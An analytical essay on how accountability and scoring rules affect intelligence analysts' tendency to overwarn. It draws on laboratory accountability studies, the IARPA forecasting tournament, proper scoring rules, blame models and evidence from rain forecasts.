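Siegel-Jacobs and Yates proposed two reasons why outcome accountability might do harm. First, results depend partly on luck, so people who answer for them may fail however carefully they work, and the resulting stress makes their thinking rigid. Second, people are told to be accurate but not how. People who answer for their process know they will be safe if they use methods they can defend, and they have a reason to concentrate on those methods.

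The explanation fits the experience of analysts, who cannot control whether an enemy attacks, but it has little direct support. Sluga knew of only one study in this literature that had measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. He also doubts that guidance explains much of the difference, because the typical process instruction only tells people to be ready to explain themselves. The best-supported idea is that people under process accountability reason more deliberately, but the findings conflict. One eye-tracking study found that people searched harder for information under process accountability, whereas Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information people looked up.

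Process accountability also has a risk, which is that people who know which procedures their superiors approve of can follow them whether or not the procedures work. Patil and colleagues describe this conformity as political cover, because employees can say they followed procedure if things go wrong.

If following the procedure protects analysts after a miss, they no longer need to inflate their estimates to protect themselves. But it would also protect analysts who followed a bad procedure and missed an attack that others might have seen coming. Rules that require analysts to describe the worst case, but not to estimate how likely it is, would make overwarning the safe way to comply.

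Process accountability may also offer incomplete protection. Markman and Tetlock had participants make investments, some of which nearly failed or nearly succeeded. When an investment nearly failed, participants who answered for their process were less satisfied with their decision and then put less money into that investment than those who answered only for results. An analyst under process review who barely caught a plot in time might react the same way and start warning at lower probabilities, even though the process had worked.

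### How far do the experiments resemble an office?

Patil and her colleagues argue that laboratory experiments have made process accountability look better than it is in practice. Experimenters usually told participants that they would have to explain their methods, without saying which methods they approved of. Participants could not guess their audience's views, which made it the ideal audience described in Lerner and Tetlock's review. Real organisations have manuals, training courses and established ways of doing things, so employees know what a reviewer wants to see. Conformity should therefore be much more common at work than in the laboratory.

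Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may also have come from experimenters treating the process groups with more respect. People in those groups usually expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that somebody values it. People in the outcome groups often either got no interview, only a bonus for good results, or had to explain why they had succeeded or failed. Small changes of wording can have a similar effect, since "help us to understand" sounds friendlier than "justify" or "defend".

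Analysts may have some reason to see a plan to score their results as a sign of distrust. In a field study that Patil and her colleagues cite, support for outcome accountability was strongest among managers who suspected that the people being held accountable would behave opportunistically when nobody was looking. But scoring doesn't have to imply distrust, since a manager can introduce a scorecard as a way for analysts to learn. A process review can also imply distrust if the manager introduces it as a check on people too careless to choose their own methods.

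Outcome accountability also has some evidence in its favour. In one experiment, people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow a rule the experimenters had given them and looked for something better. Patil and her colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can lead people to improve on poor procedures, although departing from the rule would be a fault if the rule were sound. Sluga cites a further finding, relevant to agencies unsure of their methods, that people do better under outcome accountability when the approved process is wrong for the task.

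Patil and her colleagues warn that hybrid accountability, a compromise that judges people on both process and outcomes, often goes wrong. In studies of teams that received both individual and collective rewards, people concentrated on one goal and neglected the other. An analyst might similarly polish the reasoning in every report and ignore the accuracy score, or do the reverse.

Sluga is less troubled that the experiments were artificial. He argues that if an unusual arrangement works in the laboratory, organisations can consider adopting it. An agency could recreate the unpredictable audience, for example by rotating reviewers who favour different methods and do not announce their preferences. But analysts might soon learn those preferences, since colleagues talk and reviewers acquire reputations.

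### Bugs that nobody is afraid to miss

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they cannot show whether people grow careless, learn to please a reviewer or improve with practice over time. Tetlock and others later studied accountability among forecasters over ten months. The laboratory tasks also had known answers, which participants often learned within seconds, whereas analysts may wait months to find out what happened or never find out.

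Their scoring rules are a more serious limitation. Hoffmann and colleagues awarded

20 − (j − y)²/7.625

points for each judgment, where j was the participant's estimate of the bug's toxicity and y the true value, with no points for errors of more than about 12. Squaring the error removes its sign, so a participant who was five units too high lost 3.3 points, and so did one who was five units too low. Nobody could gain by exaggerating the danger.

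Suppose that a participant thinks a bug's toxicity is equally likely to be 10 or 20. Under the actual rule the best answer is the average, 15. Now let an underestimate cost nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. The expected loss from answering x, between 10 and 20, is proportional to

(x − 10)² + 9(20 − x)²,

which is smallest at x = 19. The participant's beliefs have not changed, but the best answer has risen by four units.

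An experiment with this rule could test whether process accountability reduces overwarning. Some participants would expect to explain their answers and others would not, and the experimenters would count overestimates and underestimates separately. The reviewer's instructions would matter a lot, because a participant who wrote 19 could explain the evidence for 10 and for 20 well enough to satisfy a reviewer who checked only for thoroughness. The reviewer would discover the exaggeration only by asking what the participant believed the toxicity to be and why the written answer was higher.

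## What happened when forecasters were held accountable for ten months?

Most laboratory experiments on accountability lasted a single session, but in 2014 a group of psychologists ran one for ten months inside a forecasting tournament funded by the US government. They judged some forecasters on their accuracy, some on the quality of their reasoning (process accountability) and some on both. Those judged on accuracy made the best forecasts, although most laboratory studies had favoured process accountability. But the scoring penalized a miss no more than a false alarm, so these forecasters had no reason to overwarn. The experiment is evidence about how to make forecasts more accurate, but it did not test a cure for defensive overwarning.

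### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sponsored the tournament as part of a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) traces the tournament to Fischhoff and Chauvin's report, which had urged agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts. Five research teams recruited their own forecasters and sent probabilities to an independent evaluator every day.

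IARPA supplied the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Each needed an unambiguous answer, usually within a year. IARPA looked for events with a chance between 10% and 90%, because it considered others too easy.

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that the team beat the benchmark, a simple average of another group's forecasts, by about 70%. That improvement was bigger than the other four teams' combined, and IARPA stopped funding those teams after two years.

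IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* describes the program's aim as combining the judgments of many intelligence analysts. Good Judgment's forecasters were volunteers recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a degree and had to take about two hours of tests. Those who made at least 25 forecasts received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. The only reward for accuracy was status, through leaderboards and, for the top 2%, a place on an elite team.

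The project scored forecasters on the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, on which someone who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. Every day's forecast counted, so forecasters did better if they were right early and updated when the news changed.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to conditions to test what improved forecasts. Some took a 45-minute course that taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence, and its benefits lasted through the forecasting year. People who discussed the questions in online teams did better than those who worked alone. In the second year, the project put the top 2%, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. They scored 0.25 on average in the first week of a question, about as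 well as untrained individuals did in the last week (0.26). Because the project had picked these people for their ability, the effect of the elite teams can't be separated from the skill of their members.

### Were the forecasters well calibrated?

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 of the volunteers on 344 questions over three years. It compared the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened. The abstract reports overconfidence of 3%, falling to 1% with training and teamwork. The overall gap in the detailed results is slightly smaller, with forecasters 65.4% sure on average and right 63.3% of the time.

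| Overconfidence, in percentage points | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Teamwork helped mainly by making people more accurate, while training helped mainly by making them less confident. Even untrained people working alone did well compared with earlier research, which found an average gap of about nine points between confidence and accuracy. But when forecasters said they were 100% sure, they were right only 84% of the time, and the worst of these forecasts were made soon after a question opened.

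It is less clear why the volunteers were so well calibrated. They were good from the start and did not improve with extra years of experience, so they do not seem to have learned calibration gradually from feedback. Moore and colleagues suspect it helped that forecasters expected a score, received regular feedback and felt accountable to the researchers and each other. But the study had no comparison group without these conditions, so it could not test this explanation.

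These figures also cannot rule out overwarning, for much the same reason as the Canadian ones. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of war looks too cautious when peace is still more likely and too confident when war is more likely, so the two errors can cancel out in the average.

Forecasters in the tournament had to give a probability for every possible outcome, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. Moore and his colleagues chose this format because earlier research had found that it stops people from inflating the probability of the one outcome they are thinking about. It could therefore reduce the tendency Friedman found among military college students to lean towards whatever outcome a question mentions. An agency could require the same of its analysts at almost no expense, though an analyst could still inflate a threat on purpose.

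### Three groups and one set of advice

The accountability experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015, the tournament's fourth year. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to three groups of just over 600. About two-thirds of each group worked in teams and the rest worked alone. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, including whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015 and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June.

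All three groups took the same 90-minute course on forecasting. It taught them to look for comparable cases, search for information, update their forecasts regularly, review their past mistakes and study the people and institutions with power over the outcome. At the end, they learned how they would be judged.

The outcome group was told that only accuracy mattered, however they achieved it. The process group was told that they would be judged on the quality of their forecasting and explanations, and that bad luck on a question could not lower their score. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

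The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from behaviour. The researchers searched three years of tournament data for the habits that best predicted accuracy. For people working alone, they chose four: how often a person updated each forecast, how many links they put in their explanations, how many news stories they opened, and how many substantial comments they wrote. Each habit counted equally, and the researchers rescaled the totals so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 50. Team members also earned credit for taking part in discussion. Forecasters knew the general method but not which habits counted, which made it hard to collect points just by clicking on links.

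The other half came from peers. About 11 forecasters from outside the experiment, who were not competing with the people they judged, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for its usefulness and for how insightfully it applied the course's advice. The researchers adjusted for harsh and lenient raters and again rescaled the results to a range of 0 to 50.

This was a more realistic form of process accountability than the usual laboratory instruction to be ready to explain oneself. Like most employees, forecasters knew what good practice looked like but could decide which advice suited a question. However, the peer review could miss overwarning. The researchers removed the probability from each explanation before raters saw it, so raters could not tell whether the number followed from the argument. A forecaster could have written a balanced account of the evidence, given an inflated probability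 and still earned full marks from the raters.

### Which group did best?

Each day the researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the average. For each group, they also recorded how often readers changed a forecast after seeing one of that group's explanations.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the averaged forecasts (0 to 2) | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
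| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group scored about the same as someone who gave the correct answer a 63% chance on every yes-or-no question. The equivalent for the process group is 59%. The difference is modest, but much too consistent across the questions to be a likely accident.

The gap between the outcome and process groups grew, both while a question was open and over the season. Among individuals, the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group pulled ahead on later ones, which a single laboratory session could not have revealed. Over the whole season, the difference between individuals was small. It was just statistically significant on the Brier score, and it disappeared when the researchers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of the squared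 distance. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group throughout, so having two goals does not seem to have confused them, though Patil and her colleagues had feared it might.

Chang and colleagues think that people who are held accountable for results are freer to experiment and to drop standard practices that are not working. But they also found that in all three groups, the people who reported using the course's advice most often were the most accurate, so dropping that advice does not seem to explain the outcome group's success.

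Feedback may be a simpler explanation for the outcome group's greater accuracy. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group could see how each question had turned out, but their monthly scores measured something else, and they got a full breakdown of their accuracy only after the season ended. Hybrid forecasters received both kinds of score and were nearly as accurate as the outcome group. If frequent accuracy scores produced the gain, an agency could give them to analysts privately, for learning, without making careers depend on them. The experiment can't show whether they did, because the groups held accountable for accuracy were also the ones that received the scores.

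The process score might also have been a poor target. Habits that go along with accuracy do not necessarily cause it. Someone who opens many news stories may forecast well because they are curious about the subject, and rewarding other people for opening stories will not make them curious. The researchers had good evidence for their guidelines, but they acknowledge that they could design each system only once and that different guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

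### More persuasive, but no more accurate

Process accountability did have an advantage in communication. Readers were almost 30% more likely to change a forecast after reading an explanation from the process group than one from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the forecast more accurate. The average improvement per change was about the same whichever group wrote the explanation, so the process group helped its readers more only because it changed their minds more often.

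An agency might value persuasive writing, since a correct warning is of no use if officials ignore it. But having to explain themselves made these writers more convincing without making them more accurate, which could make overwarning worse in an agency. An analyst who had learned to write persuasively would be more likely to convince officials of exaggerated threats as well as real ones. Readers in the tournament were somewhat protected from being misled because they were trained forecasters and the writers had nothing to gain by misleading them.

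### Is any accountability better than none?

Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters held accountable for outcomes with forecasters who were not held accountable at all. The averaged forecasts of the unaccountable group scored 0.411, against 0.282 for the accountable group. This difference is more than twice the gap between process and outcome accountability. The researchers present it as evidence that accountability improves forecasting, but it comes from the weakest comparison in the study.

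Both groups used a separate platform from the main experiment. Most participants had heard of the tournament through the press, and they faced fewer entry requirements. The paper contradicts itself on how the researchers formed the groups. According to its description of the method, they randomly assigned newcomers to the two groups, but according to its results section, the groups were not well matched because assignment to the unaccountable group was not random. This caveat may have been meant only for comparisons with the main experiment, but it appears beside the figures for the separate platform. If assignment was not random, keener or more knowledgeable people might have ended up in the accountable group.

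The accountable forecasters also took a training course of about 15 minutes, while the others took none. To check whether this mattered, the researchers compared outcome-accountable people on the main platform who had taken the longer course with others who had not. The untrained scored 0.269 and the trained 0.277, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the check used different people, and its result is odd because the project had found in earlier years that training made individuals more accurate.

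The difference in feedback is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to the method description, the unaccountable group received no feedback on their reasoning or results. They may have done worse because they couldn't learn from their mistakes, or because they lost interest and didn't update their forecasts as events changed. Neither explanation would show that accountability improves people's thinking.

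The researchers also estimate that, compared with no accountability, outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did. They combined the gap on the separate platform with the gap between process and outcome in the main experiment, so every doubt about the unaccountable group also applies to this estimate. The comparison among the three accountable groups deserves more trust because it does not depend on the unaccountable group.

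### From volunteers to warning officers

The tournament gave forecasters many chances to learn from feedback. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average over the first three years, and in the fourth the outcome group saw new scores every week or two. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold with less feedback. The outcome group's advantage appeared only as the season went on, and an officer who watches one border for signs of an invasion may wait years for a single informative result.

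The questions were also unlike many that warning officers face. IARPA looked for events with a chance between 10% and 90%, which tended to exclude the improbable disasters that analysts are most tempted to overwarn about. Steven Rieber, who managed ACE, described other limits in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. Forecasting cannot directly establish whether a country has a nuclear weapons programme now, the kind of question American analysts got wrong about Iraq. Nobody can score a prediction that "friction will grow" between China and Taiwan, although policymakers find such statements meaningful. An agency can sometimes avoid these problems by asking a more precise question, such as whether inspectors will report finding a weapons programme by a given date.

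The volunteers had chosen to have their accuracy measured. Working analysts were less willing, and the government's case study notes that some hesitated to give numbers that anyone could score. Anonymity made it easier for forecasters to risk being scored, which is encouraging for research, but analysts who overwarn to avoid blame do so because their superiors know who they are.

It is also uncertain whether the methods that made the volunteers more accurate would correct a tendency to overstate danger. *Bias, Information, Noise*, a later analysis of the four years of forecasts, separates bias (consistent error in one direction) from noise (random scatter), and finds that reducing noise played a surprising part in the improvement. Defensive overwarning is a bias, so an agency could remove all the noise from its analysts' estimates and still have every estimate ten points too high.

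The tournament's records might show whether forecasters overestimated threats even without a reason to. IARPA (2017) announced the public release of millions of Good Judgment forecasts. Researchers could check whether the probabilities given for threats, such as missile tests and armed clashes, were higher than the rate at which those events occurred. If the records also identify the accountability groups, researchers could see whether any overestimation was smaller in one of them. However, the data would still come from people whom nobody would blame for missing an attack.

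One of the tournament's misses shows how little was at stake. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Mellers and colleagues report that the trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

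Forecasters answered an average of 48 questions that year, so a score of 1.44 on one question would have added 0.03 to a typical person's average. An equally confident false alarm would have added the same amount. The forecasters who had drifted below 20% slipped a little in the rankings and continued forecasting.

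## Does scoring probability forecasts remove the incentive to overwarn?

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes the incentive to overwarn if analysts care only about their scores, because they expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. But exaggerating a rare threat worsens the Brier score very little, and an analyst who expects heavy blame for a missed attack will accept a slightly worse score to avoid that blame. Rain forecasts offer a rough test outside the laboratory, because official and commercial forecasters predict much the same weather under different pressures. At least one commercial forecaster overstated low chances of rain, although its software may have been the cause.

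### Why honesty earns the best Brier score

Suppose an analyst believes that an attack has probability p but reports r. The penalty will be (1 − r)² if the attack happens and r² if it does not, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The analyst cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects the uncertainty of the event. The Brier score is proper because the penalty for misreporting, (r − p)², is zero when the report r matches the belief p and grows as r moves above or below p.

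An analyst who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying 10%. Saying 40% adds 0.3², or 0.09, which doubles the expected penalty to 0.18. Ten such threats would typically produce one attack. An honest analyst would lose 0.81 on the attack and 0.01 on each of the other nine threats, for a total of 0.90. An analyst who said 40% each time would lose 0.36 on the attack and 0.16 on each of the others, for a total of 1.80. The honest analyst therefore gets credit for correct all-clears that nobody investigates, even without a separate bonus for them.

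The squaring is essential because analysts scored on the plain distance between forecast and outcome would learn to report every threat they thought less than 50% likely as impossible. An analyst who believed a threat was 10% likely and reported a probability of r would expect to lose 0.1(1 − r) + 0.9r, or 0.1 + 0.8r, which is smallest when r is zero.

Tetlock and Mellers recommend probability scoring partly because it discourages analysts from slipping their own values into their estimates. Because errors in both directions count equally, analysts who inflate a threat to make policymakers notice it can expect worse scores. How much worse depends on how likely the threat was to begin with.

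### The small price of exaggerating a rare threat

Under the Brier score, an analyst who believes an attack has a 1% chance but reports 10% adds 0.09², or 0.0081, to the expected penalty. Reporting 59% instead of 50% adds the same amount, because the increase depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio. For an official deciding whether to mobilise troops, the tenfold exaggeration matters far more. Yet exaggerating a hundred 1% threats in this way would add only 0.81 to the total expected penalty, less than the 0.98 an honest analyst would receive for forecasting 1% before a single attack that happened.

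The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is stricter about small probabilities. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the analyst gave to what happened. If an attack happens, an analyst who said 1% loses 4.6 points and one who said 10% loses 2.3. If it doesn't, they lose about 0.01 and 0.11. An analyst who believes the probability is 1% but reports 10% loses an extra 0.071 points on average, more than four times the extra 0.016 lost by one who believes it is 50% but reports 59%.

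Under logarithmic scoring, an analyst who says 0% before an attack receives an infinite penalty. An agency can forbid that answer, but an honest analyst who said 1% still loses 4.6 points when the attack happens. A proper score gives honest forecasters the best average they can expect, but they can still get an occasional terrible result. Analysts who dread one humiliating score more than a mediocre average may therefore still overwarn defensively, saying 10% when they believe 1%.

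### How many forecasts would expose it?

Luck can hide exaggeration for a long time. Suppose two analysts each judge a different set of 100 threats, and every threat has a 1% chance of leading to an attack. One analyst always says 1% and the other always says 10%. About 21% of the time, the exaggerator will get the better Brier score because more attacks happen to fall on the honest analyst's list. With the logarithmic score, the exaggerator will do better about 6% of the time.

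A reviewer can catch the exaggerator sooner by counting attacks instead of comparing average scores. If forecasts of 10% were accurate, four or five attacks should follow 46 of them, and the chance of seeing fewer than two would be less than 5%. If the true chance of an attack is 1%, the chance of seeing fewer than two is 92%. A reviewer with 46 forecasts will therefore usually detect a tenfold exaggeration. Detecting that an analyst says 2% instead of 1% takes about 1,000 forecasts, even if the reviewer accepts a one-in-five risk of missing it.

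A warning officer who makes five such judgments a year would need nine years to produce 46 forecasts and 200 years to produce 1,000. An agency could pool the forecasts of many analysts, but the result would show only that the office overwarns, not which analysts are responsible. The calculations also assume that the threats are independent. If one war could set off several of them, the reviewer would need more forecasts.

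### What happens when blame is added to the score?

Analysts rarely care only about their scores. The following model is an illustration and not a measurement of any agency. Suppose the agency's penalty is k times the squared error, where k represents how much one forecast's score matters to the analyst's career. If the attack happens, outsiders add blame of B(1 − r). An analyst who said 0% receives the full blame B, one who said 50% receives half of it, and one who said 100% receives none. The expected total is

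k[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] + pB(1 − r).

Raising the report slightly adds to the expected scoring penalty at a rate of 2k(r − p) and reduces the expected blame at a rate of pB. The analyst does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

r = p(1 + B/2k),

up to a maximum of 1. Blame multiplies whatever the analyst believes by a fixed factor.

| Blame for a miss | Belief of 1% becomes | Belief of 10% becomes | Belief of 40% becomes |
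|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| One-fifth of k | 1.1% | 11% | 44% |
| 4 times k | 3% | 30% | 100% |
| 20 times k | 11% | 100% | 100% |

To keep the exaggeration down to a tenth of the probability the analyst actually believes, the score on one forecast has to matter to the analyst five times as much as full blame for a disaster (k = 5B), which is the case in few careers.

Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose promotion depends on an analyst's average score for the year, and the agency gives that average ten times as much weight as blame for a miss. If the analyst makes 50 forecasts, each contributes only a fiftieth of the average, so k is a fifth of B. An analyst who believes the probability of a threat is 10% will then report 35%. Collecting more forecasts makes exaggeration easier to detect, but it also makes each forecast matter less to the analyst. An agency could reduce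 this conflict by scoring serious threats separately, so that dozens of routine questions do not dilute their weight.

Blame may drop to zero at a threshold instead of shrinking smoothly as the stated probability rises. Suppose an inquiry spares everyone who gave an attack at least a 10% chance and blames everyone else in full. An analyst who believes the chance is 5% can escape blame by writing 10%. This raises the expected scoring penalty by 0.05², or 0.0025, times k, but lowers expected blame by 0.05 times B. The analyst therefore does better by reporting 5% only if k is more than 20 times B.

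An agency can therefore make the score matter more or try to reduce the blame. A long record of scored forecasts might help to reduce the blame, because an analyst could show an inquiry that events rated at 3% had happened about 3% of the time, and that the attack under investigation was one of those events. Tetlock and Mellers think that agencies with such records could answer sceptical legislators with evidence instead of assurances about their staff's professionalism. But the 3% estimate could still look careless in hindsight.

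### Do weather forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain?

The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler concluded from American programmes that weather forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Tetlock and Mellers count meteorologists among the few groups that have proved well calibrated.

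Commercial weather forecasters need to please an audience, and the audience seems to treat errors much as the public treats intelligence failures. The statistician Nate Silver made this argument in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Why Do We Force Weather Forecasters to Lie to Us*, he writes that people don't mind a sunny day after a forecast of rain but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. In another passage, which a reader posted on Econlib, he describes a "wet bias" in most commercial forecasts that is probably deliberate and is worse in more consumer-facing forecasts. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016), Silver's book ranks the National Weather Service as the most accurate, followed by The Weather Channel and then local television.

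*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) provides the most detailed evidence of a wet bias. It compares rainfall records with about 169,000 of the company's forecasts, collected for 42 American cities between November 2004 and January 2006. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. On average, same-day probabilities were 5 percentage points too high, and almost 9 points too high in the warmer half of the year.

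This resembles overwarning about unlikely threats, because the exaggeration was greatest where the true chance was low. The Brier score also penalizes such exaggeration only lightly. Saying 20% when the true figure is 5.5% overstates the chance nearly fourfold but adds only about 0.02 to the average score.

A larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), found a different pattern. It examined almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010, and compared the National Weather Service with The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to businesses. The figures below are for forecasts made one day ahead.

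| Forecaster | Season | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service | April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| The Weather Channel | October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| The Weather Channel | April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| CustomWeather | October–March | 27.6% | 30.7% |
| CustomWeather | April–September | 26.0% | 32.4% |

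It rained more often in CustomWeather's rows because its forecasts covered 24 hours, while the others covered 12. Only The Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain, by less than a point in the warmer months. In the earlier study, its next-day forecasts for those months were more than 6 points too high. The two studies used different locations and collected the forecasts at different times of day, which may explain part of the change. But viewers presumably disliked unexpected rain as much in 2009 as in 2005, so if their anger alone caused the bias, it should have appeared in both periods.

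Some local forecasters made the opposite error and understated the chance of rain. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, followed forecasts in Oklahoma City for 14 months from January 1994. Only two of the media outlets gave numerical chances of rain, and these were too low, especially for days further ahead. When these outlets forecast a 0% chance, it rained about 12% of the time. They could have improved their long-range forecasts by moving them towards the base rate instead of towards zero. One city is a small sample, but it shows that forecasters who depend on an audience do not always exaggerate the chance of rain.

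### Software, display rules and other explanations

Bickel and Kim suggest that The Weather Channel's editing software caused its wet bias. Its meteorologists edited a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers, including the probabilities, that would match the new description. The program classed any probability up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated low probabilities as almost interchangeable. Either the software or the meteorologists' fear of missing rain could explain why the bias in these low probabilities appeared when people edited the computer's forecasts. The company could have tested which explanation was right by letting some meteorologists edit the probabilities directly.

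A display rule may also explain some of the official service's apparent understatement of the chance of rain. Its website never showed a 0% chance and seldom showed 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as 0%, as they thought most readers would. Some forecasts of 10% therefore probably entered the data as zeros, and the official forecasters may have been better calibrated than their published figures.

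The Weather Channel deliberately distorted some forecasts. It avoided giving a 50% chance of rain because it believed viewers would think the forecaster didn't know. But in a country where it rains on about a fifth of days, 50% is well above the usual chance. The computer-generated forecasts for eight days ahead often gave 60% instead, even when no rain followed. Forecasters can therefore distort probabilities out of concern for their audience, even if they have no fear of missing rain.

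*Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports on a 1972 questionnaire answered by 689 National Weather Service forecasters. About half said they were affected by how they thought the public interpreted their rain probabilities. Some moved their forecasts towards a definite yes or no, and others moved them towards the base rate. Unlike defensive overwarning, these adjustments would not push every forecast upwards, but they show that even forecasters working for a public service do not always report exactly what they believe.

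None of these studies compared forecasters whose scores affected their careers with similar forecasters whose scores did not. Official forecasters also learn within a day or so whether it rained, which could improve their calibration without any reward for accuracy. The evidence from rain forecasts therefore shows that professionals can state useful probabilities to a public that sometimes misunderstands them, but not how much of their success is due to scoring.

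### How forecasters can game a score

Even if analysts aren't blamed for misses, they can improve their scores without improving their judgment, most simply by choosing easy questions. In the western United States, it rains so seldom between April and September that a forecaster who stated the region's base rate every day would have had a Brier score of about 0.055. The National Weather Service's next-day forecasts for the whole country took skill, but they scored 0.110 in those months, which is twice as bad. An analyst could likewise score well by forecasting every month that a dozen stable countries will not have a coup.

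To allow for difficulty, weather researchers use a skill score:

1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(Brier score from always stating the base rate).

A forecaster who always states the base rate gets a skill score of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Skill scores can rank forecasters differently from Brier scores when some have harder forecasts to make, as CustomWeather did with its 24-hour forecasts. For next-day forecasts in the cooler months, Bickel and colleagues found that CustomWeather had a worse Brier score than The Weather Channel (0.119 against 0.098) but a slightly better skill score (0.438 against 0.420).

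A skill score is only a partial remedy, because dividing by a figure that depends on the outcomes can make a proper score improper. It also requires a base rate, and people can disagree about which earlier cases to count for a rare event such as a nuclear test. An agency can avoid much of the problem by having someone else choose the questions, as IARPA did in its tournament, and by comparing only analysts who answered the same ones.

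Analysts can also escape a bad score by writing forecasts that nobody can score. Brooks and colleagues had to exclude some Oklahoma City outlets from their analysis of rain because these offered only pictures of clouds or phrases such as "kind of crummy". Tetlock and Mellers invented a typical intelligence forecast, in which a new North Korean leadership will quite likely continue its policy of threats, but a sharp shift towards confrontation or conciliation is possible. An analyst could claim to have been right whether North Korea changed nothing, attacked Seoul or reformed its economy. Analysts can do the same by adding conditions, such as saying that China might break up, but only if its leaders manage their problems badly and the world economy stalls.

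Tetlock and Mellers' preferred remedy is to define events precisely enough to pass a "clairvoyance test". A person who could see the future should be able to say whether the event happened without asking what the analyst meant. Agencies would also need a rule for forecasts that fail the test. They could score each one as a 50% forecast, as Mandel and Barnes did when they checked the Canadian results. Vague wording would then be one of the most heavily penalised ways to give a warning. An analyst who wrote that an unlikely attack "could" happen would usually lose 0.25, compared with 0.01 for saying 10%.

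Rankings create a different incentive, because a forecaster who wants to come first has to beat everyone else, not just do well on average. Suppose 51 analysts all believe that an attack has a 10% chance of happening, and the agency will promote whoever scores best on that question. If the other 50 say 10%, an analyst who says 0% has a 90% chance of winning outright. But if the other 50 say 0%, an analyst who also says 0% has only about a 2% chance of winning, because a random draw would have to break the tie. Giving any higher figure raises that chance to 10%, because the analyst wins alone if the attack happens. The chance is the same whether the analyst says 10%, 50% or 100%, so the contest does not discourage exaggeration in this case.

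Luck matters less when there are more questions, but analysts who are behind near the end of the year still have a reason to gamble. The Good Judgment Project's leaderboards carried a similar risk, although its volunteers were fairly well calibrated. An agency can remove the temptation by giving analysts a fixed reward for each point they score, so that nobody gains from a rival's bad luck.

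## How can a correct all-clear be credited without rewarding missed threats?

A correct all-clear spares a country needless precautions, but an agency that rewards every one equally encourages its analysts to dismiss threats that are small but real. A proper scoring rule avoids this by basing credit on the probability the analyst stated. However, when no attack follows a warning, the score can't show whether the warning was wrong or deterred the attacker. Tornado forecasters don't have that problem because their warnings don't affect whether a tornado occurs. Their records suggest that a profession can cut its false alarms quickly, but misses more threats when it does.

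### Who has asked for credit, and for what?

The political scientist Steve Chan argued in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* (1979) that accuracy alone is not enough to assess a warning, because the policy context in which people make and use it matters too. He also argued that retrospective case studies contain important biases, so readers should be cautious about explanations of a warning failure that come after the event. This is a reason to distrust inquiries that work backwards from a disaster, but it is not a proposal to count all-clears.

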